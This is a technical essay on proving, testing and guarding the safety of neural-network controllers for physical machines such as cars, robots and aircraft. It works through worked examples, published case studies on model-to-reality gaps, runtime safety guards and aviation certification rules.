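Sometimes the engineer knows which terms can appear in the equations but not their coefficients. Suppose the uncontrolled small system has the form x′ = ax³ + bx. Two measurements, x′ = 0.125 at x = 0.5 and x′ = 1 at x = 1, uniquely determine a = 1 and b = 0. The equation is then known, so every proof method for known dynamics can be used.

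In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recovered the dynamics of a system with two state variables from a single run of seven noise-free samples, using six candidate terms that included exponentials and squared sines. A learner and dReal then found a valid barrier, a network with four hidden units, on the second attempt. The 1,000 training states came from the fitted model, so they required no further experiments.

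A wrong list of terms undermines the proof without any visible error. If the real system also contains 0.1x⁵, measurements at 0.5 and 1 give a = 1.125 and b = −0.025. In the fitted model, k = 1.62 brings every start up to 1.2 back to zero. In the real system, the push at 1.2 is 1.977 and the pull is only 1.944, so a run starting there escapes. A third measurement at 1.2 would have revealed the mismatch, so it is worth keeping some data back to check the model.

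Noise is easier to handle if it has a known bound. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) derive conditions that cover every model consistent with the data. If noisy measurements of the small system showed only that a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, with b = 0, the controller would need k above 1.1 · 1.44 = 1.584 for starting states up to 1.2. Hu and colleagues also verify the region around the target that Chang and colleagues left unverified in *Neural Lyapunov Control*. A solver checks the states outside a small ball, and a separate analysis of the linearised system covers the states inside it.

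Both methods require the right list of terms. Samari and colleagues say that when engineers instead fit a neural network or another general model, it is hard to quantify how much the model differs from the real dynamics. They add that this largely limits fitted models to linear systems and particular classes of nonlinear systems.

### Does a guarantee need more data?

The amount of data depends mostly on what the engineer is willing to assume. For the two statistical checks below, the confidence is 99.9999 per cent. The third row assumes that the equations contain only products of up to three state variables, and it gives the minimum number of samples:

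| Check | Samples with 6 variables | Samples with 12 variables | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, no violation | 13,816 | 13,816 | Under 0.1% of states violate the condition |
| Random runs, no failure | 13,816 runs | 13,816 runs | Under 0.1% of such runs fail in the time tested |
| Fitted model, no noise | 84 | 455 | The exact equations, ready for a proof |
| Grid with a known Lipschitz constant, 20 points per axis | 64 million | 4 × 10¹⁵ | If every point passes with enough margin, no state violates the condition |

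The two statistical checks are forms of testing, even when they test a certificate. The fitted model and the grid lead to proofs, but each proof depends on a premise that the data cannot fully confirm. An almost-barrier falls between testing and proof. It comes close to a proof for most of the boundary, but gives no guarantee about the remaining part or about runs that might reach that part.

Gao's call for more simulation and sampling is therefore right for black-box systems, where samples are the only evidence. But turning a statistical guarantee into a proof requires an assumption, however many samples there are. A good assumption can greatly reduce the data needed, as Wooding and colleagues show with seven samples.

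Which samples an engineer can get also matters. Chang and Gao concede that their method uses data inefficiently, because every policy update changes the closed loop and the critic has to learn from new runs. Qin and colleagues need many samples close to the safety boundary, and they found certification much harder on TORCS, which cannot start the car in an arbitrary state. Collecting those samples on a real road would mean repeatedly driving a car close to losing control.

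## What does a proof about a model say about the real machine?

With k = 1.5, the small system passed its check for every start with |x| ≤ 1.2. That proof used the equation x′ = x³ + u. Suppose the cubic term of the real machine is slightly stronger, so that x′ = ax³ + u. The condition to prove becomes

V′ = 2x²(ax² − 1.5) < 0 whenever 0 < |x| ≤ 1.2,

which holds only if a is below 1.5/1.44 ≈ 1.042. An error of about 4 per cent in one coefficient therefore breaks the guarantee. With a = 1.2, a run from 1.2 reaches the unsafe set |x| ≥ 2 in 0.55 time units.

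The main objection to proofs about machines is that the machine can differ from the model or do harm that the specification leaves out. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasts ordinary software, whose correctness is defined for a fixed and known model of the computer, with robots, whose environment the designer knows only partially.

Learning the controller and the proof together can make the problem worse. If training also penalises effort, it will produce the smallest k that passes, which is barely above 1.44. At k = 1.45, a model error of 0.7 per cent would invalidate the proof. An engineer choosing k by hand would probably have left a larger margin.

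### What room for error costs

A robust certificate meets its conditions for every model in a given set, as in Hu and colleagues' method for noisy data. If a can be anything from 0.8 to 1.2, the largest value is the worst case at every state, so the proof requires k above 1.2 · 1.44 = 1.728. In most systems, no single model is the worst case at every state, so the verifier has to treat each uncertain coefficient as another variable to split, which can add as much computation as another state variable.

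The required action also grows, from 1.80 to more than 2.07 at x = 1.2. If the motor cannot produce more than 2, no controller can cover a = 1.2 at that state, and the engineer has to certify a smaller region. Keeping k = 1.5 would limit the certified region to |x| < 1.118.

A stronger pull also requires faster sampling. If the controller holds each action for a time h, one step near zero turns x into about (1 − kh)x. Once kh exceeds 2, every correction overshoots and leaves the state further from zero. The limit on h is about 1.33 for k = 1.5 and 1.16 for k = 1.728.

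An engineer can choose the range of models by measuring the machine. In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) run the robot through a series of tests and compute the set of outputs that the model allows for each test. The model is "reachset conformant" if every measurement lies inside the set for its test. Their program searches for the model with the smallest sets that still contain all the measurements. It can adjust the controller at the same time, because the model with the smallest error is not always the best for control.

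An older approach looks for a single set of parameter values that agrees with all the measurements. According to Liu and colleagues, it often found none on real robot arms, so engineers had to increase the assumed disturbance by hand.

A robust proof still depends on conformance tests to connect it to the machine, and only finitely many can be run. If the small system's runs gave values of a between 0.95 and 1.04, the proof for k = 1.5 would cover all of them, but a heavier load the next day might give 1.05. Applied to the model, the zero-failure bound means that if about 300 fresh tests produce no measurement outside the sets, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of similar tests would produce one.

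### Where the gap comes from

The examples in this table use k = 1.5 and starts up to 1.2:

| Source of the gap | Example | Can a proof absorb it? | Can a test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing dynamics | a = 1.05 instead of 1 | Yes, if the error has a known bound | Yes on the machine, but not in a simulator with the same mistake |
| Sensor error | At 1.2, the reading is 0.05 too low | Yes, if the error has a known bound | Yes, if the fault occurs during the test |
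| Sampling and delay | The controller holds each action for 1.4 time units | Yes, if the model includes the timing | Yes, also in a simulator that reproduces the timing |
| Hazard missing from the specification | The motor overheats at actions above 1.75 | No, until someone adds it | Only if the damage shows or someone looks for it |
| Conditions outside the assumed set | A run starts at 1.3 | Only by enlarging the set | Only if the test includes such conditions |

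If a proof allows for an error, the property it establishes may be weaker. For example, if readings may be off by up to 0.1, any k above 1.571 keeps the state within 1.2, but runs may settle about 0.1 away from the target.

The last two rows contain the cases that neither method catches. If nobody has thought of a hazard, neither the specification nor a simulator will include it, though a field test might reveal it by accident. A condition outside both the assumed set and the test programme will first appear in service.

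### A highway proof that disagreed with the simulator

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) compared a proof with a simulator in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. Their task was a case study for the ABZ conference, in which a neural network drives a car along a highway lane and must not hit the car ahead. They wrote the model in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with continuous motion, and proved it safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

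Their proof has a built-in margin because it assumes that the car ahead may brake as hard as any car can, while the controlled car can rely only on its weakest guaranteed braking. Suppose both drive at 20 metres per second, the car ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the controlled car at 5. The car ahead stops after 25 metres and the controlled car after 40, so the gap must be more than 15 metres plus a car's length. If the controlled car is coasting and may take another second to react, it needs 20 metres more. Because this condition is an inductive invariant, the proof covers trips of any length.

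Prebet and colleagues used the proof to derive a formula for which of three actions (brake, idle or accelerate) are safe in each state. A network is safe if it picks an action the formula allows in every state the invariant includes.

The networks supplied with the case study did not match its written description, so the proof did not apply to them. Their "brake" action only lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. If the car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, braking lowered the target to 15, so the car still sped up. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network whose actions set the acceleration directly.

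This network failed verification. In 3.6 hours the verifier found 14,917 regions of states with unsafe actions. Simulated runs from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's usual traffic, and braking would have avoided all of them. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, runs from these regions produced 3,593 crashes. In a separate test, the car ahead braked hard and the controlled car had only its weakest braking. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without a runtime guard, and in none when a guard derived from the proof could overrule it.

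Prebet and colleagues trace these failures to the simulator. Its cars rarely brake hard, its brakes always deliver full power, and its runs start from a small part of the allowed states. For a second network, they made emergency stops common during training and varied the starting states. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car, so the zero-failure bound puts its failure rate for such starts below 0.3 per cent. Yet the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions, and runs from them produced 4,852 crashes in usual traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. These results are compatible because the random starts may seldom fall in the unsafe regions.

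Some of the crashes seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 cases in usual traffic and 40 behind a braking car, the controlled car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which should have been safe. The simulator's arithmetic caused these crashes. The simulator moves the cars in short time steps, typically treating their speed as constant during each step. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second stops after 40 metres, but with ten steps per second the simulated car takes 41. The error is smaller for a slower car ahead, so the simulated gap between the cars shrinks too much. With shorter steps these crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

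Prebet and colleagues call the mismatch between the model and the simulator a "model2sim gap" and conclude that the simulator is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. They treated their model as correct because the written specification supports it, but they warn that in other projects the model may be wrong. They did not compare the model or the simulator with real traffic. We can work out mathematically which of the two is right about the stopping distance, but we need data from real roads to know how hard other drivers brake.

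### Proved controllers on a real car

The best hardware evidence comes from Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*. They trained networks to steer a one-tenth-scale car through a hallway with a right-angled turn. The car's lidar measures distances along 1,081 rays, but verification could handle only about 40, so the twelve networks tested on the car took 21 as input. The property to be verified was that the car, starting anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide, stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds.

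A reachability tool proved this for seven of the twelve networks. For five of them it was enough to divide the starting range into pieces of 0.5 centimetres, while two needed pieces of 0.2. Ivanov and colleagues then drove every network ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions, first with most of the reflective surfaces covered and then without covers. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall:

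| Networks | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Five proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Two proved only with 0.2 cm pieces | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five not proved | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One network with a valid safety proof crashed in all ten runs in the uncovered hallway. In the model, each lidar ray returns the distance to the nearest wall. In the real hallway, a shiny surface can deflect a ray, so the lidar registers open space and the network steers as if no wall were there.

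Ivanov and colleagues interpret the runs in the covered hallway as evidence that verification correlates with safe behaviour when the model is accurate. Their figures support this only weakly, because 90 per cent of the unverified networks' runs were safe, compared with 91 per cent for the verified networks. Some lidar faults remained even with the hallway covered, and they caused the crashes there.

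In the uncovered hallway, how hard a network was to verify was a better guide to its safety than whether it had been verified. A proof can use large pieces only if neighbouring starts lead to similar runs, and a network with this property is probably also less sensitive to bad readings. But the same training algorithm produced all five networks in the first row, as well as a sixth that crashed the verification tool and was still safe in nine of ten uncovered runs. The training algorithm may therefore explain the difference.

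Once the team knew the cause, they reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five rays near the turn. With those rays missing, the network that had always crashed in the uncovered hallway was safe in 24 per cent of simulated runs, and one that had been safe nine times out of ten was safe in 83 per cent. The team could not train a network that handled the missing rays.

### Adding the sensor fault to the proof

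Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) included the fault in the model in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*. They trained a network on 115 recorded runs to predict which rays fail at each position of the car. They added a "denoiser", a small network that reconstructs the correct distances before the controller uses them. They then proved that one of the earlier controllers, together with the denoiser, takes the turn safely from the same 20-centimetre range despite the predicted faults.

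A proof can account for a sensor fault, but doing so took roughly 270 times as much computation as the original proof for this controller. The original had 40 pieces that took a little over two hours each, while the new one had 8,236 pieces that took about three hours each.

The link to the real hallway is still uncertain. The fault model predicted all 21 rays correctly in only 87 per cent of scans, and Waite and colleagues measured this on the runs they had used for training. They also simulated four of the earlier controllers with the fault model but without the denoiser. The simulated cars were safe in 88, 92, 98 and 29 per cent of runs, while the real ones had been safe in 80, 90, 90 and 0 per cent. The model overestimated safety in every case, and most for the worst controller. Waite and colleagues left testing the verified combination on the car to future work.

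### The general case against guarantees

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His argument applies to any controller, although he is responding to proposals such as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), which calls for AI systems to have quantitative safety guarantees relative to a model of the world.

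Dickson's best evidence is that no engineered machine today comes with a proof of how it will behave in the world, although such a proof would be very valuable. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which ruled out certain bugs but did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent.

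Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong. The racing car example partly supports this view, since asking when a lidar fails quickly identifies the shiny surfaces.

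*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model need not be exact. For example, it can be true that a temperature stays below 50 degrees even if nobody knows the temperature. Robust certificates use the same idea. A proof for every a up to 1.2 covers a machine with a = 1.05 and one with a = 1.13. Proofs in this field also cover whole sets of starting states, which answers Dickson's objection that a proof needs precise data about initial conditions. Dickson also expects guarantees to last only for short periods. Inductive proofs have no time limit, but their assumptions are more likely to fail over a longer run.

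The other part of the reply is that every safety argument depends on assumptions, and a proof makes them explicit, so people can test them beforehand or monitor them in operation. This works well when the assumption is a bound on a number, such as the highway car's weakest braking, which anyone can measure on a test track.

It works less well for an assumption that nobody labelled as one. The lidar equations gave each ray the distance to a wall, and a reader would have had to notice that this excludes reflections. Finding that an assumption is false doesn't restore the guarantee either. Prebet and colleagues wanted one of their guards to act only while the traffic behaved as modelled. The simulator differed so much from the model that this check would have switched the guard off in most states, so they relaxed the check.

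The assumptions must also be more accurate when a more capable adversary might exploit them. Omohundro, another advocate of provable safety, says that weak models often suffice against a typical human adversary but not against a powerful AI looking for flaws in the design. But even an ordinary saboteur could have crashed the racing car by putting a mirror in the hallway.

Missing hazards are a harder problem. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objects that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because it would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that a specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as harm is always incomplete. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests listing states to avoid instead of defining harm. This makes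 a proof possible, but the proof does not cover any harm outside the listed states.

The reply also recommends the approach for systems that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids, and describes it as less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do. City driving belongs to the second group, and Seshia and colleagues had similar doubts about modelling rush-hour traffic.

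### Do tests have the same problem?

Defenders of proofs can fairly point out that simulated tests rely on a model too. The highway networks drove perfectly in their own simulations, and the first did so partly because the cars ahead rarely braked hard.

A simulator can even rank controllers in the wrong order. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls this a "performance flip". It recommends that researchers publish their hardware, control rates and measured delays, since small timing differences can affect stability in racing. The small racing car showed a similar flip between two versions of one real hallway. With the reflective surfaces covered, one network was safe in nine of ten runs and another in eight. With them uncovered, the first was never safe and the second was safe in nine runs.

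Simulation has an advantage over proof because it can include effects that would make verification very slow. For example, removing five rays from a simulated scan takes a small change to the program, while a proof that covered failing rays took thousands of separate calculations.

The reply does not work against tests on the real machine, because they need no model of the reflections. Ten seven-second runs were enough to show that a proved controller was unsafe in the uncovered hallway, and they would have shown it even if nobody had suspected the lidar. But those runs are evidence only about that hallway. A hallway with a glass door would need new runs, just as a proof about it would need a new model.

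## How are proofs, tests and runtime guards combined in practice?

An engineer can also leave the network unproved and put a small guard program between it and the motors. While the machine runs, the guard checks what the network does and steps in before the state becomes unrecoverable. Only the guard needs a proof. Where Gao's formula, ∃V ∃g ∀x Φ(V, g, x), asks for a certificate and a whole controller, a guard needs only

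∃V ∀x ∃u Φ(V, u, x).

At every state the certificate covers, some action u must meet the conditions, and the guard must be able to find it. This requirement doesn't involve the network, so the network can be any size and can be retrained without redoing the proof. This makes guards the main alternative to building the proof into the controller.

In the examples below, the state of the system x′ = x³ + u has to stay within |x| ≤ 1.2. Its motor can produce any action u between −2 and 2.

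### Switching to a backup

The simplest guard is the Simplex architecture, which goes back to the computer scientist Lui Sha. It pairs the unverified controller with a proved backup:

1. The engineer proves the backup. Here u = −1.5x keeps every start with |x| ≤ 1.2 inside that range.
2. The engineer works out how far the network could push the state between two checks. If the guard checks every 0.1 time units, the worst action (+2) takes x from 0.88 to 1.19.
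3. While |x| is at most 0.88 at a check, the network stays in charge. Above that, the backup takes over until |x| has fallen to, say, 0.5.

The guard does not take the network's action into account. At x = 1.0, the backup replaces an action of −1.2 even though that action would move the state inward. The backup therefore controls the whole band from 0.88 to 1.2, even if the network would handle it well.

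### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield checks the action as well as the state. To build one, a program divides the states into cells and considers a list of possible actions. It removes the unsafe cells, then repeatedly removes every cell where all actions might lead to a removed cell, until there are no more to remove. In each remaining cell, the shield allows only the actions that are certain to lead to a remaining cell.

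Suppose the small system can choose among −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and holds each action for 0.1 time units. From x = 1.1, the action −2 leads to 1.02 and −1 leads to 1.14, so the shield allows both. The action 0 leads to 1.26, so the shield blocks it along with 1 and 2.

A shield can also run during training, so that the learner doesn't have to crash in order to learn. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, describe one study in which shielded agents learned better than unshielded ones. In their view, the key drawback is the need for prior information about the system's model.

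A guard can also work with risk instead of certainty. Bingzhuo Zhong's thesis *Formal Methods for Sandboxing Controllers in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) proposes a supervisor that uses the run so far to estimate the risk of a violation if it accepts the network's next action. If the supervisor rejects the action, a "safety advisor" running in parallel supplies another. Zhong applied the architecture to several simulated systems and a physical quadrotor. The design fits Gao's shift towards quantified risk, but puts the calculation in the guard.

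### Making the smallest safe correction

A barrier-function filter changes the network's action u_net as little as possible. At every control step it solves

minimise ‖u − u_net‖² subject to B′(x, u) ≤ −γB(x) and |u| ≤ u_max,

where B is a barrier function (zero or less inside the safe set) and u_max is the motor's limit. In most machines the rate of change of the state depends linearly on the action, so the barrier condition has the form a·u ≤ b. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a small onboard computer can usually solve in time. As long as the motor's limit doesn't matter, the solution is

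u = u_net − max(0, a·u_net − b) · a/‖a‖².

Take B = x² − 1.44 and γ = 1, and suppose the network outputs −1.1 at x = 1.1. The condition is

2.2·(1.331 + u) ≤ 0.23, so a = 2.2 and b = −2.698.

The network's action gives a·u_net = −2.42, which exceeds b by 0.278. The filter subtracts 0.278/2.2 = 0.126 from the action and sends −1.226 to the motor. The state still moves outward at a rate of 0.105, which the condition permits inside the set. The permitted outward speed falls to zero at x = 1.2. At x = 0.5, any action up to 1.065 passes, so the filter almost never changes the network's action.

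### What the guard still needs

All three guards depend on a valid certificate. Suppose the motor can produce at most 1.5, but the engineer keeps the same B. Beyond x = 1.145 the cubic push is stronger than the motor, so the state can't be brought back. Yet at x = 1.15 the filter still finds a solution, −1.47, and the state moves slowly outward. The filter has no solution only from about 1.156, where the condition requires more than 1.5. If the safe set is |x| ≤ 1.1 instead, no state needs an action larger than 1.331, and the filter always works.

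The engineer therefore has to prove in advance that a correction exists at every state in the set. Like other checks over all states, this gets harder in higher dimensions. Kushwaha and Biron list feasibility and deadlock as open problems for barrier filters. The robot stuck behind a pillar is an example of deadlock, since the filter removes its motion towards the pillar and no other motion is left, so it stays safe but never reaches its goal.

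The guard also depends on an accurate measurement of the state. If the sensor reads 0.05 too low when x is 1.2, the filter accepts a control of −1.47, which is too weak to cancel the push of 1.728, and the state leaves the set. In the mirrored hallway, a guard that used the racing car's lidar would have lacked the same distance readings as the network and would probably have let the car drive into the wall.

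The guard also needs a model, but often a much simpler one than a proof about the network would need. In *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) guard a robot arm that has learned motions from human demonstrations. Their low-level controller cancels the known forces on the arm, so the hand's acceleration equals the commanded acceleration plus a bounded error. The guard's model therefore includes only the hand's position and velocity, which are six variables in three dimensions, regardless of how many joints the arm has or how it learned the motion. A program divides these states into cells and computes a backup that reaches the goal while avoiding obstacles. If the obstacles move, the program recomputes the backup during operation.

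Kumar and colleagues tried this on a real robot and concluded that the guarantees hold in the real world. A few successful runs can't establish that, because the guarantee depends on the error staying within its bounds. But an engineer can measure that error on the arm, which is easier than verifying a large network.

### Does a guard make testing easier?

Suppose the target is less than one accident in a million trips. By the zero-failure bound, showing this for the whole machine takes about 3 million trips without an accident. With a guard, an accident happens only if the network takes a dangerous action and the guard fails to correct it. If each has a probability below one in a thousand, the target is met, and showing this takes about 3,000 tests of each without a failure.

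That is a 500-fold saving, but it holds only if the engineer tests the guard in the conditions where the network goes wrong. If glare or a mirror disturbs the network and the guard at once, a guard that passed 3,000 tests in good conditions may fail nearly every time it is needed. Giving the guard its own sensors helps more here than running more tests.

The guard's proof still holds after the network is retrained, but the road tests of comfort and performance have to start again, because the retrained network might trigger the guard far more often. In the highway study by Prebet and colleagues, the guard prevented a crash in almost every run behind a hard-braking car, so the network contributed little to the safety of those runs.

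### Proving that the network never needs the guard

There is a middle course between guarding a network and learning its certificate. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a control envelope, a rule that lists the safe actions in each state without choosing among them. Their method, VerSAILLE, has three steps:

1. A theorem prover shows that any controller that stays inside the envelope is safe for unlimited time.
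2. A program turns the envelope into a formula that relates the state to the action and contains no differential equations. This is the formula that a runtime guard would check.
3. A network verifier searches all states in the proof's invariant for one where the network's action violates the formula. If none exists, the network inherits the safety proof.

A car closing in on another at 10 metres per second, with relative braking of 5 metres per second squared, needs 10²/(2·5) = 10 metres to brake, so the invariant requires a gap of at least 10 metres. If the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, holding the speed until the next decision uses up another metre, so the envelope allows this only if the gap exceeds 11 metres. The verifier then has to show, among other things, that the network does not hold the car's speed at a gap of 10.5 metres.

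The formula for the envelope includes the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore bound each curve above and below with straight line segments and use an existing verifier to search for violations. The network is linear in some region around any violation found, so an exact solver can check whether the violation is real. Given enough time, this procedure always returns "safe" or "unsafe", never "unknown".

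They applied it to three systems. For cruise control, analysing networks with two or four layers of 64 units took between 47 and 300 seconds. The larger network was unsafe, and the program listed every region of states where its action was wrong. A controller that steers an airship in wind had performed very well in trials, and the team discovered only through verification that unlikely gusts made it provably unsafe in large parts of the state space.

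The largest case was a prototype that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each of its networks has 270 units, and the previous advisory determines which one runs. For intruders in level flight, the results were:

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | None |
| Six advisories to climb or descend at a given rate | All unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 h each | 5,259 to 49,428 each |

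In one failing run, the pilot has been told to climb when the network switches the instruction to a steep descent. Six seconds later, the aircraft nearly collide. The two proofs don't cover intruders that climb or descend, and a partial search found failures in those cases too. The proofs also leave out the "clear of conflict" advisory.

VerSAILLE needs an envelope that has already been proved. For the aircraft, specialists had proved one in earlier work, so the difficult physics was worked out before any network was involved. But that work can be reused, because a retrained network needs only the third step again.

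Six of the eight networks failed, and Teuber and colleagues say a shortage of networks that are safe over unlimited time is holding up further case studies. This supports Gao's complaint about verifying finished controllers. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch proposes an alternative to learned certificates: making the envelope part of the training reward, so that the network learns to stay well inside it. A verifier then checks the trained network, and a runtime guard covers any regions where it still fails.

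### Checking the proof's assumptions while the machine runs

Mitsch's framework also includes monitors that check the model itself by comparing what happens with what the proof assumed. If the small system starts at x = 1.0 and u is held at −1.2 for 0.1 time units, the model predicts x = 0.977. If the real cubic term is 1.2x³, x stays at 1.000 instead, and a sensor accurate to 0.01 detects the difference after one step.

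The warning is useful only if the backup can still control the system. Here it can, because u = −1.5x controls the stronger system for |x| up to 1.118, but the same warning at x = 1.15 would come too late.

### What certifying bodies accept

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, allows but does not require applicants to use formal analysis instead of some reviews and tests. This analysis relies on written requirements to prove the software against, and there are none for a trained network's detailed behaviour.

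Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give another reason the old rules fit badly. Software testers usually measure how much of the code their tests have run. In a neural network every unit takes part in every calculation, so one test can reach 100 per cent coverage while showing almost nothing about how the network behaves.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe the response of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In its guidance, EASA asks for "learning assurance", which means evidence about the data, the training process and how well the network generalises. One objective is to provide quantified bounds on generalisation, which applicants typically support with extensive tests and some theory. EASA is exploring formal methods for networks, among other techniques,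 as acceptable evidence, so a proof is at most optional.

EASA's initial policy accepts only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none in components at the two most critical assurance levels. A network that flies an airliner would presumably be at one of those levels, so the policy would currently exclude it even if it came with a proof.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. Binding rules are further behind. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the first proposal prepares for systems that assist or cooperate with people, and that a second, planned for 2026, will cover the separate fields of aviation. When EASA (2026) summarised its approach for Asian and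 Pacific authorities in September, the assurance evidence it listed included verification, validation, robustness testing and performance monitoring. Verification could include proof, but the summary does not mention it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues single out a small Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions and its training data. Based on these, Collins and the FAA agreed on how to demonstrate the network's compliance. In its roadmap, the FAA favours starting with such low-risk functions and with networks that stop learning before they enter service.

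The Collins network only advises the pilot, who makes the decisions, so the agreement sets no precedent for a network that moves the control surfaces. The listed evidence also includes no proof about a closed loop. Andrew Dickson has observed that no engineered machine comes with a proof of its behaviour in the world, and this would apply to learned controllers too.

Under UL 4600, the developer of an autonomous vehicle prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, is also built around such an argument. A proof can be part of the evidence under either document, but neither requires one.

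So developers invest in proofs for engineering reasons, or to persuade a regulator who could also be persuaded by other means. This weakens the claim that the lack of formal assurance is the main obstacle to deployment, at least as far as written rules are concerned.

### Dividing the work for one car

Suppose a network sets a car's acceleration from camera images, and a guard with its own radar can overrule it every 0.1 seconds. The engineer keeps the braking limits from the highway example (at least 5 metres per second squared for the car, at most 8 for the car ahead) and assumes the radar overstates the gap by at most half a metre.

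At 20 metres per second, these limits again require a gap of 15 metres. Coasting until the next check uses another 2 metres, so the guard allows coasting if the measured gap is at least 15 + 2 + 0.5 = 17.5 metres. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared until the next check raises the required gap to 18.3 metres. At a measured gap of 18 metres, the guard lets the network coast but replaces any command to accelerate that hard.

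| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A car that obeys the guard's formula never hits the car ahead, on a trip of any length | Proof, under the three assumptions |
| The guard's code computes the formula correctly | Proof or conventional software tests |
| The car can brake at 5 | About 3,000 test stops without a failure, for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 |
| The radar error stays within half a metre | Tests against a more accurate instrument |
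| The network drives smoothly and seldom triggers the guard | Simulation and road tests, repeated after retraining |
| The road still has enough grip and the radar is working | Monitoring during the trip |

The proof doesn't cover the camera and doesn't need to, because the guard never uses it. An engineer who wanted the guard to intervene less often could also verify a small network against the formula, as Teuber and colleagues did, but couldn't do this for a network that takes images as input.

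The assumption about grip is the hardest to monitor. Test stops on wet and dry roads don't cover ice, and gentle braking doesn't show how hard the car could brake, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs such as temperature and wheel slip. If these suggest that maximum braking has dropped to 4 m/s², the car needs 10 metres more to stop, and even if it brakes immediately, it needs a measured gap of at least 25.5 metres. The proof therefore doesn't cover a car that is following at 18 metres when it reaches the ice. The guard can brake at once, but until the gap has grown enough, the car's safety depends on the driver ahead not stopping suddenly.
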